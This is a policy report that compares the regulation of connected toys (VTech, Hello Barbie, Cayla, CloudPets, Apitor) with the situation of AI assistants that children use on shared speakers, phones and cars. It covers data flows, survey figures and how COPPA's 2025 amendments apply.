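# Lessons from connected toy regulation for AI assistants that children use but that are not made for them

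## What is a connected toy, and how does AI reach children it was not made for?

A connected toy is a toy that exchanges data over the internet or Bluetooth, usually through a companion app and a company's servers. Regulators have dealt with these toys for about ten years. Children now also talk to AI systems in household speakers, phones and cars that companies sell mainly to adults. Under most child-protection rules, the first question is whom a product is made for.

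Mattel's Hello Barbie, an early talking toy, recognized a child's speech and answered from a script. An AI toy is a connected toy whose replies come from a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Hello Barbie's narrow, task-specific software with newer toys from companies such as Curio and Bondu. The newer toys run on models similar to those behind adult chatbots and inherit their inaccuracy and unpredictable behavior.

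A general-purpose assistant, such as Google's Gemini or Amazon's Alexa+, is an AI system that answers open-ended requests from anyone. Many people use these assistants on a shared device, meaning a product that several people use without each signing in, like a home speaker or a car's voice system. Google calls its own speakers, smart displays and smart clocks "shared devices".

AI that was not built for children reaches them through toys and through software updates to products their families already own. Raicu, in *Bunnies that switch voices, sunflowers that claim to be cacti*, quotes the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund on toys for ages 3 to 12 that run on the technology of adult chatbots, which the chatbot companies did not recommend for children. According to Google's help page for parents, a child has access to Gemini once the household has upgraded its speaker to Gemini for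 Home. A parent who bought a speaker for timers and songs may therefore now have a language model at home without having shopped for one. In April 2026, Google also began adding Gemini to cars, including cars already on the road, as Agnihotri (2026) announced in *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter*.

### How many children use assistants and chatbots

Young children use voice assistants far more than chatbots, according to their parents. *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids* draws on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,054 US parents of children aged 12 and under, conducted in May 2025. In the age breakdown, titled *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch*, 37% of parents said their child used a voice assistant, including 46% of those with a child aged 8 to 10. For chatbots, the share was 7% among parents of children aged 8 to 10 and 15% among parents of children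 aged 11 or 12.

Children report much higher chatbot use than parents do. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 58% of the 9- to 12-year-olds in a March 2026 survey of 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 said they had used a chatbot. Ten months of growth and the slightly older age group probably explain part of the gap. It also seems likely that parents don't know about much of their children's chatbot use.

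Among 9- to 12-year-olds who use AI, 37% use it on a shared family device. That figure may well undercount the use of talking devices, because the definition of AI that the children saw listed chatbots, search summaries and image generators but not speakers or voice assistants. In the UK, Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) found that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds used AI. Eleven percent had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend".

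Ownership of AI toys is harder to estimate. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) cites a December 2025 survey of 1,004 parents of children up to age 8, in which 49% had bought an AI toy or were considering it. That figure does not separate the two groups.

### The path of a spoken question

The microphone in a home speaker is on nearly all the time, but the speaker does not transmit continuously. Software on the device compares incoming sound with the acoustic pattern of a wake word such as "Alexa". According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, an Echo speaker neither stores audio nor sends it to the cloud until the device detects that word or someone presses a button. Then a blue light comes on and the device streams the recording of the child's voice from the home to Amazon's servers, including a fraction of a second of audio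 from before the wake word.

Some Echo owners could once choose to have the device process their commands itself. Amazon withdrew the option on March 28, 2025, as it added generative AI to Alexa, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*. When a household joins Alexa+, Amazon turns on a mode that accepts follow-up requests without the wake word on compatible devices, so a child can continue a conversation that a parent started.

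On the server, speech recognition turns the recording into text, and the language model usually works from this text. Any clues to the speaker's age in the voice are lost by then, unless the company has run a separate check on the recording.

The model receives other text along with the question, such as the company's instructions and earlier parts of the conversation. ToyTalk, the research system described in *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), sends its model the 12 most recent messages and a machine-written summary of earlier ones. In a system like this, the toy's apparent memory is stored text that the software resends with each question.

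A content filter can block or soften the question, the answer or both. Speech synthesis then turns the approved text into audio, which travels back over the home's Wi-Fi to the loudspeaker.

A Curio toy works in nearly the same way, though it has no wake word. Curio says the toy starts listening when someone shakes it or presses its power button, and stops when someone says "shut off", holds the button down or leaves the toy alone for ten minutes. The audio goes over Wi-Fi to the company's servers, and a parent can read the transcripts in an app.

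More companies handle a toy's data than the box might suggest. Spielwarenmesse's *AI toys monitor children with technology from Microsoft, OpenAI and Epic Games* reports that children's questions go to Microsoft's Azure cloud, where an OpenAI model writes the answers. OpenAI is therefore the model supplier, the company whose AI model another company builds into its product. Curio's own statements are a little hard to reconcile. It has said that it develops all its software and cloud infrastructure in-house, yet its *Is My Child's AI Toy Safe From Hackers?* names two outside vendors, one of them Microsoft's Azure Cognitive Services. It also mentions an unnamed AI service that holds data only for the length of one conversation. This second account is safer to rely on because it is more specific and fits the outside report.

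Companies may keep a record after the assistant replies. The table shows what they say they keep, and the terms for Google's speakers come from Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*.

| Product | What the company keeps | Use in training AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Curio toy | Transcripts for 90 days, unless a parent deletes them sooner; no recordings after transcription | None |
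| Amazon Echo | Recordings and transcripts, which the account holder can delete or set to expire after 3 or 18 months; transcripts for 30 days if the account holder chooses not to save recordings | Yes, and people review a very small sample |
| Google speaker with Gemini for Home | Voice queries for 18 months by default, while the Home History setting is on | Yes, while Home History is on |

Under the stated policies, the toy keeps less data than either speaker. Parents may not expect that, even after Amazon deletes a family's data, it may keep using systems it trained on that data.

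### One question, four devices

Suppose a nine-year-old hears Adolf Hitler's name at school and asks a talking bear who he was. The child then asks the kitchen speaker, a parent's phone and, the next morning, the voice assistant in the family car.

Even two speakers from the same company can answer this question very differently. Magid (2025), in *Amazon Upgrades Alexa with AI, and a New Echo for Kids*, put it to a children's Echo and a regular one. The children's model described a leader of Germany at a difficult time, when a big war hurt many people. The regular Echo gave a longer and more explicit answer that Magid thought would disturb young children. Magid writes for ConnectSafely, which takes money from Amazon Kids, but anyone with both devices can repeat the comparison. The two devices are nearly identical inside, and a parent can switch the children's model to an adult profile.

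If the bear works like a Curio toy, its maker doesn't need to know who is speaking. The company sells the bear for children and a parent sets it up, so the company can treat every voice as a child's. It may also know the child's rough age, since Common Sense Media's testers could set their toy accounts to ages between 6 and 13. If a grandfather talks to the bear, he gets an answer meant for a child, which does no harm.

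On the other three devices, the opposite mistake is likely. The kitchen speaker can recognize a child only if a parent has set it up to do so. On Google's speakers, that means adding the child's account and a sample of the child's voice, a feature called Voice Match. Google's *Filter Gemini for Home voice assistant responses* says that every Voice Matched user under 18 gets filtered answers. For everyone else, filtering depends on a household setting. Under "Allow all responses", guests of any age get unfiltered answers, so a visiting classmate could hear them even if the nine-year-old who lives there gets filtered ones. Parents can instead filter answers for guests or for everybody.

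Amazon's arrangement is similar. A shared kitchen Echo switches into its children's mode when it recognizes a child whose voice a parent has enrolled, according to Amazon's *Discover entertainment and education parents can trust with Alexa*. Magid found that outside that mode, Alexa treats the user as an adult.

A child who borrows a parent's phone may also be using the parent's account. Google ties some features of its Gemini app to the account holder's age. For adults in some regions, for example, Google may import calling and texting history. The child is therefore treated as an adult, unless the wording of a question suggests otherwise, and the question is saved in the parent's history. Google lets children use Gemini on their own accounts and advises parents to explore it with them. But if they do so on the parent's phone, Google has no sign that a child is there.

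In the car, Gemini runs on whichever Google Account is signed in, which is unlikely to be a nine-year-old's. Users activate it by saying "Hey Google", tapping the microphone on the screen or pressing a button on the steering wheel. Agnihotri doesn't describe any step that distinguishes the driver from a passenger, so Gemini would presumably treat a question from a child in the back seat as the driver's.

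### Two kinds of harm

The child in this example faces one set of risks from the data and another from the conversation.

The data risks are that a company may keep the recording and transcript too long, share them, train models on them or have them stolen. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* adds that toys sit in bedrooms and playrooms, where some pick up family conversations not directed at them.

The conversation risks come from what the system tells the child and how it encourages the child to become attached to it. In Common Sense Media's survey, 17% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 reported that a chatbot had said or shown them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. Only a third of those children told a trusted adult. Attachment develops more slowly. Common Sense Media points to toys that remember earlier conversations, use the child's name often and respond with apparent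 empathy. It also says that children of 5 and under cannot reliably tell AI from a real person.

How strongly children become attached to these toys is less clear. Dangol and colleagues watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with three Curio toys over two sessions in October 2025. The children treated the toys as social beings and tried to work out whether they were peers, authorities or companions. But when the toys misheard or answered oddly, the children began to test and provoke them. Because the study involved only eight children, all from an established design group, it can show that children react this way but not how often.

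The risk from what an assistant tells a child is worth separating from the risk from the data it collects, because reducing one can increase the other. To get filtered answers for a child under Google's "Allow all responses" setting, a parent must first give Google a sample of the child's voice. A household can avoid this by filtering everyone's answers, but then the adults lose the full assistant they bought. Similarly, parents can check what a Curio toy told their child because Curio stores the transcripts.

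### Three facts on which a legal duty can turn

Whether a company has special duties to a nine-year-old user can depend on whom the product is made for, who uses it, and what the company knows about that user. COPPA, the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, governs personal data collected online from children under 13. Its application depends on the intended audience and, for services aimed at everyone, on whether the company has actual knowledge that a particular user is under 13. Under a UK test, duties begin when children are likely to access a service, regardless of whom the company markets it to.

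All three facts point to a child in the bear's case, but they don't all do so for the kitchen speaker. Google sells the speaker to the whole household, surveys leave little doubt that children talk to such devices, and what Google knows about a particular speaker depends largely on whether a parent enrolled the child's voice. If a parent skips that step, the child may get unfiltered answers, and Google may have less knowledge that could trigger a duty.

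The car is the hardest of the four. Google's announcement addresses drivers, and the account is almost certainly an adult's, so only actual use points to a child. There is little evidence of that use. Pew asked parents about televisions, tablets, phones, game consoles, computers, watches and voice assistants, but had no separate category for the car.

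## What went wrong with connected toys, and what did regulators do?

Nobody disputed that the first connected toys were for children, so regulators could skip that question, which is harder to answer for a kitchen speaker, and examine what the toys did with a child's voice, photos or location. Five main cases came to light between 2015 and 2025. In most of them, the fault was an ordinary security mistake that any maker of connected devices could have made.

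### VTech

VTech, a Hong Kong company that makes electronic learning products, ran an online platform, Learning Lodge, where families downloaded apps and games for its devices. One app, Kid Connect, let children send texts, photos and voice recordings to contacts a parent had approved. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, later investigated the company. According to the FTC (2018), about 2.25 million parents had opened Learning Lodge accounts for nearly 3 million children by November 2015. About 638,000 of those children had Kid Connect accounts.

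That month, someone broke into VTech's systems. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Connected toy manufacturer improves safeguards to adequately protect children's information* (2018), the intruder began with SQL injection, a well-known attack that enters database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. VTech had not put the standard defenses against it in place and did not test its systems regularly. The intruder got from a test environment into the live systems, partly by using working passwords that VTech had stored in the test environment, and copied customer data.

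VTech stored much of that data as plain text, including parents' names, home addresses and password-recovery questions, according to the FTC's *VTech settlement cautions companies to keep COPPA-covered data secure* (2018). The company did encrypt children's photos and voice recordings, but the intruder also accessed a database that held the decryption keys. Because VTech linked each child's records to a parent's, anyone with the data could match a child's photo to a home address.

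VTech learned of the theft from a journalist. The company told Canadian investigators that the intruder seemed to want only to expose its weak security. It had no sign that the data had gone beyond a reporter and a security blogger who helped check it. The breach therefore probably did little direct harm to children, but not because of any precautions VTech had taken.

VTech settled with the FTC in January 2018, just over two years after the breach. The government alleged that VTech had broken COPPA by failing to notify parents properly, verify that the person opening an account was a parent, or keep children's data reasonably secure. It also alleged deception under the FTC Act, a general consumer protection law. VTech had promised in its privacy policy to encrypt most registration data in transit, but according to the FTC it encrypted none of it.

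VTech paid $650,000 and agreed to run a security program, with independent audits every other year for 20 years. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the order attached to the Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Unopposed Motion for Entry of the Stipulated Order* (2018). The penalty was about a dollar for each Kid Connect account, or about 22 cents per child according to The Register's *VTech hack fallout* (2018).

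The breach also affected more than 316,000 Canadian children, and Canada's privacy commissioner found that VTech had violated the country's general privacy law. By then VTech had introduced regular testing, tighter control of administrator accounts, better encryption and monitoring of outgoing traffic. The commissioner therefore closed the complaint as "well-founded and resolved".

### Hello Barbie

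Mattel released Hello Barbie in 2015 for children aged six and up. When a child pressed the doll's belt buckle and spoke, the doll sent the recording over the home's Wi-Fi to ToyTalk, which supplied its speech software. According to Harvard's *Hello, Barbie?*, the software interpreted the recording and followed a prewritten, branching dialogue to select one of about 8,000 lines recorded by voice actors. If the software could not make out the child's words, the doll asked the child to repeat them.

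ToyTalk also stored details from the conversation, and the doll could bring them up weeks later, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026). But tests by the Scandinavian consultancy Bouvet, reported in *Investigation of privacy and security issues with smart toys* (2016), found that when the doll asked for a favorite color, it sometimes gave the same sort of praise whatever the answer. Because people had written every line, though, Mattel could read everything the doll would say before selling it.

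The doll's hardware was fairly secure. The microphone was wired to the button and could not record unless someone pressed it, and the doll encrypted nearly all of its traffic. The weak points were in the app and on ToyTalk's servers. Hackett (2015), in *Hello Barbie Doll Vulnerable to Hackers*, reported that researchers had found flaws that could let an attacker eavesdrop on traffic between the app and the servers.

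In January 2016, Somerset Recon's *Hello Barbie Security* described 14 vulnerabilities, most of them in ToyTalk's websites and web services. The worst let an attacker guess a parent's password without limit, and an account gave access to a child's recordings. ToyTalk was fixing flaws while Somerset Recon was still testing, which the firm took as a sign that ToyTalk had done little security testing before launch and was relying on rewards to outside researchers. Somerset Recon also doubted that kidSAFE, a seal program whose security requirements ToyTalk had tried to meet, had strict or clear enough rules for web services.

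No regulator appears to have brought a case over Hello Barbie. Families filed a proposed nationwide class action based on alleged COPPA violations. They dropped it permanently after Mattel and ToyTalk asked the court to dismiss the case and send it to arbitration, according to *Archer Hayes v. ToyTalk, Inc. et al*, an account by Perkins Coie, the law firm that defended the companies. The dispute apparently ended without a ruling on whether the doll complied with COPPA.

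Mattel discontinued the doll in 2017. The California committee attributes the withdrawal to privacy concerns, though weak sales or the cost of running the servers may also have contributed. Raicu points out in *Speaking Ill of the Discontinued* that ToyTalk also stopped updating the app while dolls remained in children's bedrooms.

### My Friend Cayla and i-Que

My Friend Cayla, a doll, and i-Que, a robot, were toys from Genesis labeled for ages four and up. Both were essentially Bluetooth headsets in the shape of toys. Each contained a microphone and a loudspeaker, while an app on a nearby phone or tablet used Nuance's speech recognition and looked up answers on Wikipedia and a weather site.

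The Norwegian Consumer Council's *#Toyfail* (2016) examined Cayla, i-Que and Hello Barbie. The council read the terms of use and hired Bouvet to run the technical tests. It concluded that Cayla and i-Que had practically no built-in security. It also found that the terms let an outside company use children's data for almost any purpose, and that both toys contained prewritten phrases endorsing commercial products.

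Pairing a phone with a headset normally requires some proof that the phone's owner is allowed to use the headset, such as a code or a button press on the device. Cayla and i-Que had no such check, so anyone with a phone in range could connect to a toy that was switched on and not already connected, then listen through its microphone or talk through its loudspeaker. The toys appeared under obvious names like "Top Toy Cayla", and Bouvet could still find them after leaving them on for 30 minutes. It noted that a pairing button, or better still a random passkey, would have fixed the problem.

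How close did a stranger have to be? Bouvet measured the range with ordinary phones:

| Position of the phone | First connection | If the phone had connected before |
|---|---|---|
| Same open space | 13 meters | 20 meters |
| Outside a double-pane window | About 1 meter | 5 meters |
| Behind a concrete wall | Could not connect | Connected easily |

In Bouvet's tests, a stranger on the street would have had to come almost up to the window to connect to the toy, though Bouvet did not try stronger antennas. A neighbor or visitor who had previously paired a phone posed a greater danger. More worryingly, the French regulator later reported that anyone within nine meters could connect, even from outside the building.

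Germany acted first. On February 17, 2017, its telecommunications regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), announced that it had banned Cayla and worked with distributors to take such toys off the market. It relied on section 90 of the Telecommunications Act, which prohibits concealed surveillance devices. The section covers objects that pass for something else or are disguised as everyday items, and that are particularly suitable for listening to private speech or taking pictures without detection. The regulator did not have to show that anyone had spied on a child.

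Conradis (2017) reported the ban under the headline *Regulator tells parents to destroy 'spy' doll*, which went further than the regulator's own statement. The Bundesnetzagentur wrote that it expected parents to make sure the doll posed no risk. It planned no proceedings against them and did not ask shops to identify buyers. That spared families, but it also meant the regulator could not know how many working dolls remained in German homes.

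France's data regulator, the CNIL, used data protection law. According to Privacy International's *French DPA demands security fixes to connected toys*, it inspected the toys' online services in January and November 2017 and sent a questionnaire to Genesis in Hong Kong. In a formal notice dated November 20, it gave the company two months to comply with the French data protection act. A formal notice is a warning and carries no fine if the company complies in time. According to *The over-connected doll, a Toy Story gone awry* (2018), an analysis by the law firm CMS, the CNIL treated the open Bluetooth link as a breach of privacy and faulted Genesis for not telling families what happened to their data, including its transfer abroad.

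The CNIL later closed the procedure. According to IAPP's *CNIL closes formal notice against IoT toy company*, it did so because Genesis had dealt with several of the problems and the CNIL concluded that use of the toys no longer involved data processing covered by the act. That conclusion about data processing would not by itself mean that dolls already sold had stopped accepting connections from strangers.

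In the United States, advocacy groups filed a complaint about both toys with the FTC in December 2016. A year later they were still asking the agency to act, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Privacy Groups Demand Action on Toys That Spy on Children* (2017). By then, Target and Toys "R" Us had stopped selling the toys. Walmart had promised to stop, but its website still listed them that fall until another consumer group drew attention to the doll. The Consumer Federation of America added that Amazon had done nothing.

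### CloudPets

CloudPets were stuffed animals from Spiral Toys, a California company. They played messages that parents recorded in a phone app, and children could record replies. Troy Hunt, a security researcher, told CNN (2017) that parents probably hadn't considered that their children's voices were stored on an Amazon server.

The company behind CloudPets teddy bears left its customer database on the open internet without a password, and a search engine for connected devices indexed it. According to Hunt's *Data from connected CloudPets teddy bears leaked and ransomed*, the exposed system held records for 821,296 users and referred to 2,182,337 voice recordings. At least two people noticed and tried four times between December 30, 2016 and January 4, 2017 to warn the company or its hosting provider. On January 7 someone deleted the databases and left what looked like a ransom demand,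 and two more demands followed the next day. By January 13 the databases were no longer public. Hunt concluded that the company must have known of the intrusion by then, yet it had not told parents.

Spiral Toys insisted that nobody had stolen any voice recordings. The exposed database did not contain the audio files, but it listed their locations on Amazon's servers, where anyone with the address could download a file. An intruder could also log in as the parent, since CloudPets accepted one-letter passwords and its own tutorial used "qwe". With a short list of common passwords, Hunt quickly cracked many accounts. The company had also put real families' data in databases whose names suggest they were for testing.

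The toys had other security flaws that did not involve a server. In March 2018 the security firm Cure53 tested them for Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser. According to CBS News' *Amazon will stop selling connected toy filled with security issues*, the firm found that Bluetooth flaws researchers had demonstrated more than a year earlier had not been fixed. The toys also accepted replacement firmware, their built-in software, without checking where it came from, so an attacker could take control of them.

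Walmart and Target stopped selling CloudPets, and Amazon followed in June 2018, a day after Mozilla sent it the results. By then the withdrawal made little commercial difference. Threatpost's *CloudPets May Be Out of Business, But Security Concerns Remain* reported that about 20 items remained in stock, only one of them at Amazon. Spiral Toys had gone out of business the year before, so nobody was left to repair the toys in people's homes. Regulators seem to have played no part in ending the sales. Hunt argued that California's data breach reporting law applied, but there is no sign that anyone enforced it.

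### Apitor

The most recent case involves Apitor, a Chinese company that sells programmable robot toys for children aged 6 to 14, who control them with a free app. The Android version of the app included JPush, a ready-made package of code from another company in China. Developers use such packages for routine functions like notifications, but JPush also collected each child's precise location.

According to *Minor Coordinates, Major Concerns*, a summary of the complaint by the law firm Perkins Coie, the app would not connect to the robot unless the user allowed location access. It then sent the location to the outside company's servers without telling parents or asking for their consent. That company could use the data as it wished, including for advertising, according to The Record's *FTC fines toy manufacturer for allowing Chinese third-party to collect kids' data*.

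The government filed its complaint against Apitor in September 2025, with one COPPA count for failing to notify parents and obtain their consent. In its account of the case, the FTC stressed that these duties apply even when an outside company collects the data, and it recommended that companies read their code suppliers' privacy policies. JPush's supplier mentioned location tracking in its policy, while Apitor claimed in its own policy that it complied with COPPA.

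Under the resulting order, Apitor must:

- notify parents and get verifiable parental consent, meaning permission obtained by a method reasonably designed to show that the person agreeing is the child's parent
- delete the data of everyone who used the Android app, except where it had given notice and obtained consent
- keep children's data no longer than reasonably necessary, and delete it when a parent asks
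- send the FTC a sworn statement describing how it obtained consent, what data it still holds and what it has deleted

The court also imposed a $500,000 penalty but suspended it because Apitor could not pay, according to the Department of Justice's *Stipulated Court Order Resolves Allegations that Chinese Toy Maker Apitor Technology Co* (2025). Apitor will owe the full amount if it turns out to have misrepresented its finances.

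### Which legal grounds needed a toy

None of the laws in these cases applied only to toys, but some depended on features that toys have and most assistants lack, such as a disguised microphone or an audience of children.

| Legal ground | Where regulators used it | Would it cover a device for everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed surveillance | Cayla, Germany | Only if the device passes for something else |
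| Deception | VTech, United States | Yes, if the company makes a false claim |
| Missing parental consent | VTech and Apitor, United States | Only if the company has actual knowledge that a user is under 13 |
| Poor security of children's data | VTech, United States | Under COPPA, on the same condition |
| Poor security of anyone's data | VTech, Canada; Cayla and i-Que, France | Yes |

The German legal ground depended on a device's appearance. A doll with a hidden microphone fits section 90 well, and so did the children's smartwatches that the Bundesnetzagentur later banned, as CMS's *Can high-tech toys turn your child into James Bond?* reports. Section 90 probably doesn't cover a kitchen speaker or a car's voice system, however many children talk to them and however much they record, because buyers know that these devices listen and they aren't disguised as anything else. It might cover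 an assistant inside a lamp or a picture frame.

Deception is the easiest legal ground to apply to AI assistants, because it doesn't depend on the customer's age. The VTech order bars false claims about the data parents entered when registering as well as about data collected from children. But a company breaks this rule only if it says something false. VTech got into trouble for falsely promising encryption, and a company that promised nothing about encryption could not break the rule in the same way. Apitor also made a doubtful claim, that it complied with COPPA, but the government did not add a deception count.

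The parental consent requirement depended most heavily on the audience. VTech and Apitor both ran online services that the law treats as child-directed because of their content, marketing and audience, so the government didn't need to prove that either company knew a particular child's age. COPPA can also apply to products for the whole household, as the FTC's case over Amazon's Alexa illustrates, but this is harder to establish. Even a toy's users may not all be covered, since Apitor's robots were for children up to 14 and COPPA covers only children under 13.

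Security duties depend on which law the regulator uses. COPPA's security duty protects data collected from children and has the same limits on whom it covers, while the Canadian and French laws protect everybody's data. The children's ages still mattered in Canada, because the law requires stronger safeguards for more sensitive information, and the commissioner held VTech to a higher standard partly because so many of the people affected were children. That approach would suit a shared speaker quite well, because the company would owe every user some protection, and more when children are likely to be present.

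Regulators did not base any of the bans, notices or orders on what a toy told a child. Cayla and i-Que came closest to this kind of harm when they endorsed products, but the French and German regulators acted over the toys' microphones and data. This is understandable for toys that mostly spoke from a script, but it means the early cases offer little precedent for a harmful answer from a language model.

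### How well the remedies worked

Regulators were slow, except in Germany. The FTC settled with VTech about 26 months after the breach. The French notice came nearly a year after the Norwegian findings. CloudPets stayed on sale at large retailers for more than 15 months after the exposure became public. Germany banned Cayla within three months of the Norwegian report, probably in part because it had to assess only the doll and not the conduct of a distant company.

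Even Germany banned Cayla at least 13 months after the doll's weakness became public. Somerset Recon's post of January 2016 referred to news stories about researchers who had made Cayla swear by taking over its connection. Outsiders found the faults in VTech, Hello Barbie, Cayla and CloudPets, so the speed of enforcement depended on when they happened to look and whether anyone listened to them.

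The penalties were small. VTech is the only company in these five cases known to have paid one, of $650,000. Apitor's penalty was nominally $500,000, but the company may never have to pay any of it. The FTC announced a $10 million penalty against Disney over children's data on the day the government filed the Apitor complaint, according to The Record. The difference suggests that toy penalties partly reflected how little small toy companies could pay. Possible fines in Europe have since grown. The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's turnover, whichever is higher.

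Whether families ended up with a safer product depended more on where the fault was than on the regulator. VTech's main faults were on its servers, so the company could repair them for every customer at once, and the 20 years of audits give it a reason to keep them repaired. ToyTalk could patch its web services in the same way while it still supported the doll. But an open Bluetooth link is part of the toy. Germany could take Cayla off the shelves, but that did not change the dolls children already had. The CloudPets withdrawal came after the only company able to issue an update had closed.

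On this point, general-purpose assistants should be easier to fix than the toys were. Google and Amazon run the important parts of their assistants on their own servers, already update devices in people's homes, and would not go out of business over a fine. An order to change how a speaker treats children's recordings could take effect in millions of homes without a recall. But such an order needs a legal basis that covers the speaker, and the main one used against VTech and Apitor was COPPA.

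Data is harder to get back once it has left the company. Apitor must delete the location records it controls, but the outside company behind JPush also received them, and the government sued only Apitor.

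## When does US children's privacy law cover a product that everyone uses?

COPPA covers services directed to children, like those VTech and Apitor ran, and other services whose operators have actual knowledge that they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. It usually covers a kitchen speaker meant for the whole household only if the company has that knowledge.

COPPA requires a company to let parents see and delete their children's data and to keep the data no longer than necessary, in addition to the duties of notice, consent and security that the government enforced against VTech. If COPPA doesn't apply, it imposes none of these duties, even if a six-year-old talks to the company's product every day. COPPA is also only a privacy law, so it limits what a company may do with a child's recording but not what a device may tell the child.

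The FTC writes and enforces the detailed rule under COPPA. It amended the rule in 2025 for the first time since 2013, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes (FTC, 2025). FTC staff estimate that about 6,140 operators may be subject to the rule, a tiny share of the websites, apps and devices a child can reach.

### What makes a service directed to children

The FTC looks at all the circumstances, and no single factor settles the question. The rule lists:

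- the service's subject matter and language
- its visual content, including animated characters, and any activities or incentives for children
- its music and other audio
- the age of any models, and the presence of child celebrities or celebrities who appeal to children
- whether advertising on the service, or for it, is directed to children
- reliable evidence about who uses the service and whom the company intended it for

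The 2025 amendments added examples of that last kind of evidence, such as marketing plans, statements to customers or business partners, user reviews and the ages of people who use similar services. Companies objected to the use of reviews and data on similar services because they don't control either, and some feared that competitors would post false reviews. The FTC kept the examples but said it might give such evidence little weight.

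Most of these factors suit a website or a cartoon better than a voice assistant. A speaker has no models or visual style, and its subject matter is whatever someone asks about. The remaining factors are mainly its marketing and its audience. An advertisement in which a child asks a speaker for help with homework would be evidence that the speaker is directed to children, but probably not enough on its own. Surveys showing that many children talk to such speakers would also count, but the FTC doesn't treat the number of child users as decisive. It also agrees with industry that a service is not child-directed merely because its content is suitable for children.

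A company can, however, direct part of a service to children. It must then treat everyone who uses that part as a child, unless children are not that part's main audience. The children's mode on a household speaker is probably such a part, while the rest of the speaker remains a general-audience product.

### Mixed audience has a narrow meaning

In the rule, "mixed audience" covers only services that are directed to children under the factors above but do not have children as their primary audience. An online game with cartoon characters that mostly attracts teenagers might qualify. Use by both adults and children is not enough to make a family speaker a mixed-audience service.

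A mixed-audience service may ask for users' ages and give COPPA's protections only to those it identifies as under 13. If it doesn't check ages, it must treat every user as a child.

| Type of service | Whom the company must treat as a child | Does it have to check ages? |
|---|---|---|
| Primarily directed to children | Every user | No |
| Mixed audience | Users it identifies as under 13 | Yes, before it collects personal information |
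| General audience | Users it actually knows are under 13 | No |

The age check must be neutral, so the company may not preset an adult age or encourage users to lie. It can ask for a birth date or use another method that is reasonably likely to work, given available technology. Some commenters wanted the FTC to require more than a user's stated age. The FTC declined because it lacked evidence about the costs and benefits, so a child who enters a false birth year can still pass as an adult.

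Age checks would be awkward on a smart speaker. A child who answers "How old are you?" aloud has already given the company a recording of their voice, which is personal information. The amended definition lets a mixed-audience service rely on the rule's exceptions before it knows a user's age, and one of those exceptions covers voice recordings. But the company would still have to repeat the check whenever someone new spoke, whereas a website can ask once for each account.

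### How Disney's labels removed protection

Disney's $10 million settlement of September 2025 shows that the label a company chooses for its content can affect how viewers' data is used. Disney publishes videos on YouTube, a general-audience site. Since settling its own COPPA case in 2019, YouTube has required uploaders to mark each video as made for kids or not made for kids. YouTube turns off personalized advertising and comments on videos marked as made for kids. On other videos, it collects data and targets advertising as usual.

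According to the FTC, Disney often set one label for a whole channel instead of labeling each video, and so marked many children's videos as not made for kids. In 2020 YouTube told Disney it had corrected the labels on more than 300 Disney videos. The FTC alleged that Disney still kept its policy of labeling by channel. The wrong label let YouTube collect children's data for targeted advertising, from which Disney also earned money.

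Under the settlement, Disney must review whether its videos should carry the children's label. Disney may stop these reviews if YouTube adopts a way to determine its users' ages.

The FTC could bring its case against Disney because anyone can watch a Disney video and see whom it is for. An assistant's answers are harder to classify in advance. Before language models, Alexa offered children's stories and games as separate voice applications, which a company could label much as Disney was supposed to label its videos. When a language model makes up a bedtime story on request, there is no separate application to label. The nearest equivalent is the speaker's profile, so a child without one can lose protection much as a child watching a mislabeled video can.

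### What the 2025 amendments changed for devices that listen

A recording of a child's voice has counted as personal information since 2013. The amended rule adds biometric identifiers that software can use to recognize a person, such as voiceprints, which are mathematical templates of a person's voice. A smart speaker presumably stores something like a voiceprint when a parent sets it up to recognize a child.

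Companies wanted the rule to cover only identifiers they use to recognize people. The FTC refused, partly because companies could then collect sensitive data and store it for later use. But it dropped a proposal to cover all "data derived from voice data", which might have included data that cannot identify anyone. A bare estimate of a speaker's age is probably one example.

The FTC treats voice recordings more leniently. Without an exception, a company with a child-directed product would need a parent's consent before a child could ask the product for the time. In a 2017 policy statement, the FTC promised not to act against companies that collected a child's voice only in place of typed words and deleted the recording promptly.

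The amended rule turns that promise into a formal exception. A company doesn't need a parent's consent to collect an audio file of a child's voice if it:

- collects no other personal information with it
- uses it only to respond to the child's specific request
- doesn't disclose it
- deletes it immediately after responding

The company must still describe the practice in its online privacy notice. This exception would not cover a child's voice recorded by a speaker that saves requests and uses them to train AI models, as Google's does while its Home History setting is on.

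The condition about other personal information is harder to apply. A speaker can hardly answer without an internet address, and the rule counts a device's internet address or serial number as personal information if it can be used to recognize a user over time and across services. A separate exception lets companies use such identifiers to run a service, but only if they collect no other personal information. Read literally, neither exception covers a device that collects both audio and an identifier. The FTC surely didn't mean to make the audio exception useless, so companies can probably combine the two exceptions, but the wording doesn't make this clear.

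The old rule already barred companies from keeping children's data longer than reasonably necessary, and the new one explicitly says they may not keep it indefinitely. Each company must also publish a policy that explains why it collects the data, why it needs to keep it and when it will delete it. Several companies and trade groups asked for exceptions, such as for preserving game scores or serving families with lifetime subscriptions, but the FTC did not grant any. Product improvement can still be a stated purpose, so with a parent's consent a company may keep a child's recordings for a fixed and reasonable period to improve its speech recognition.

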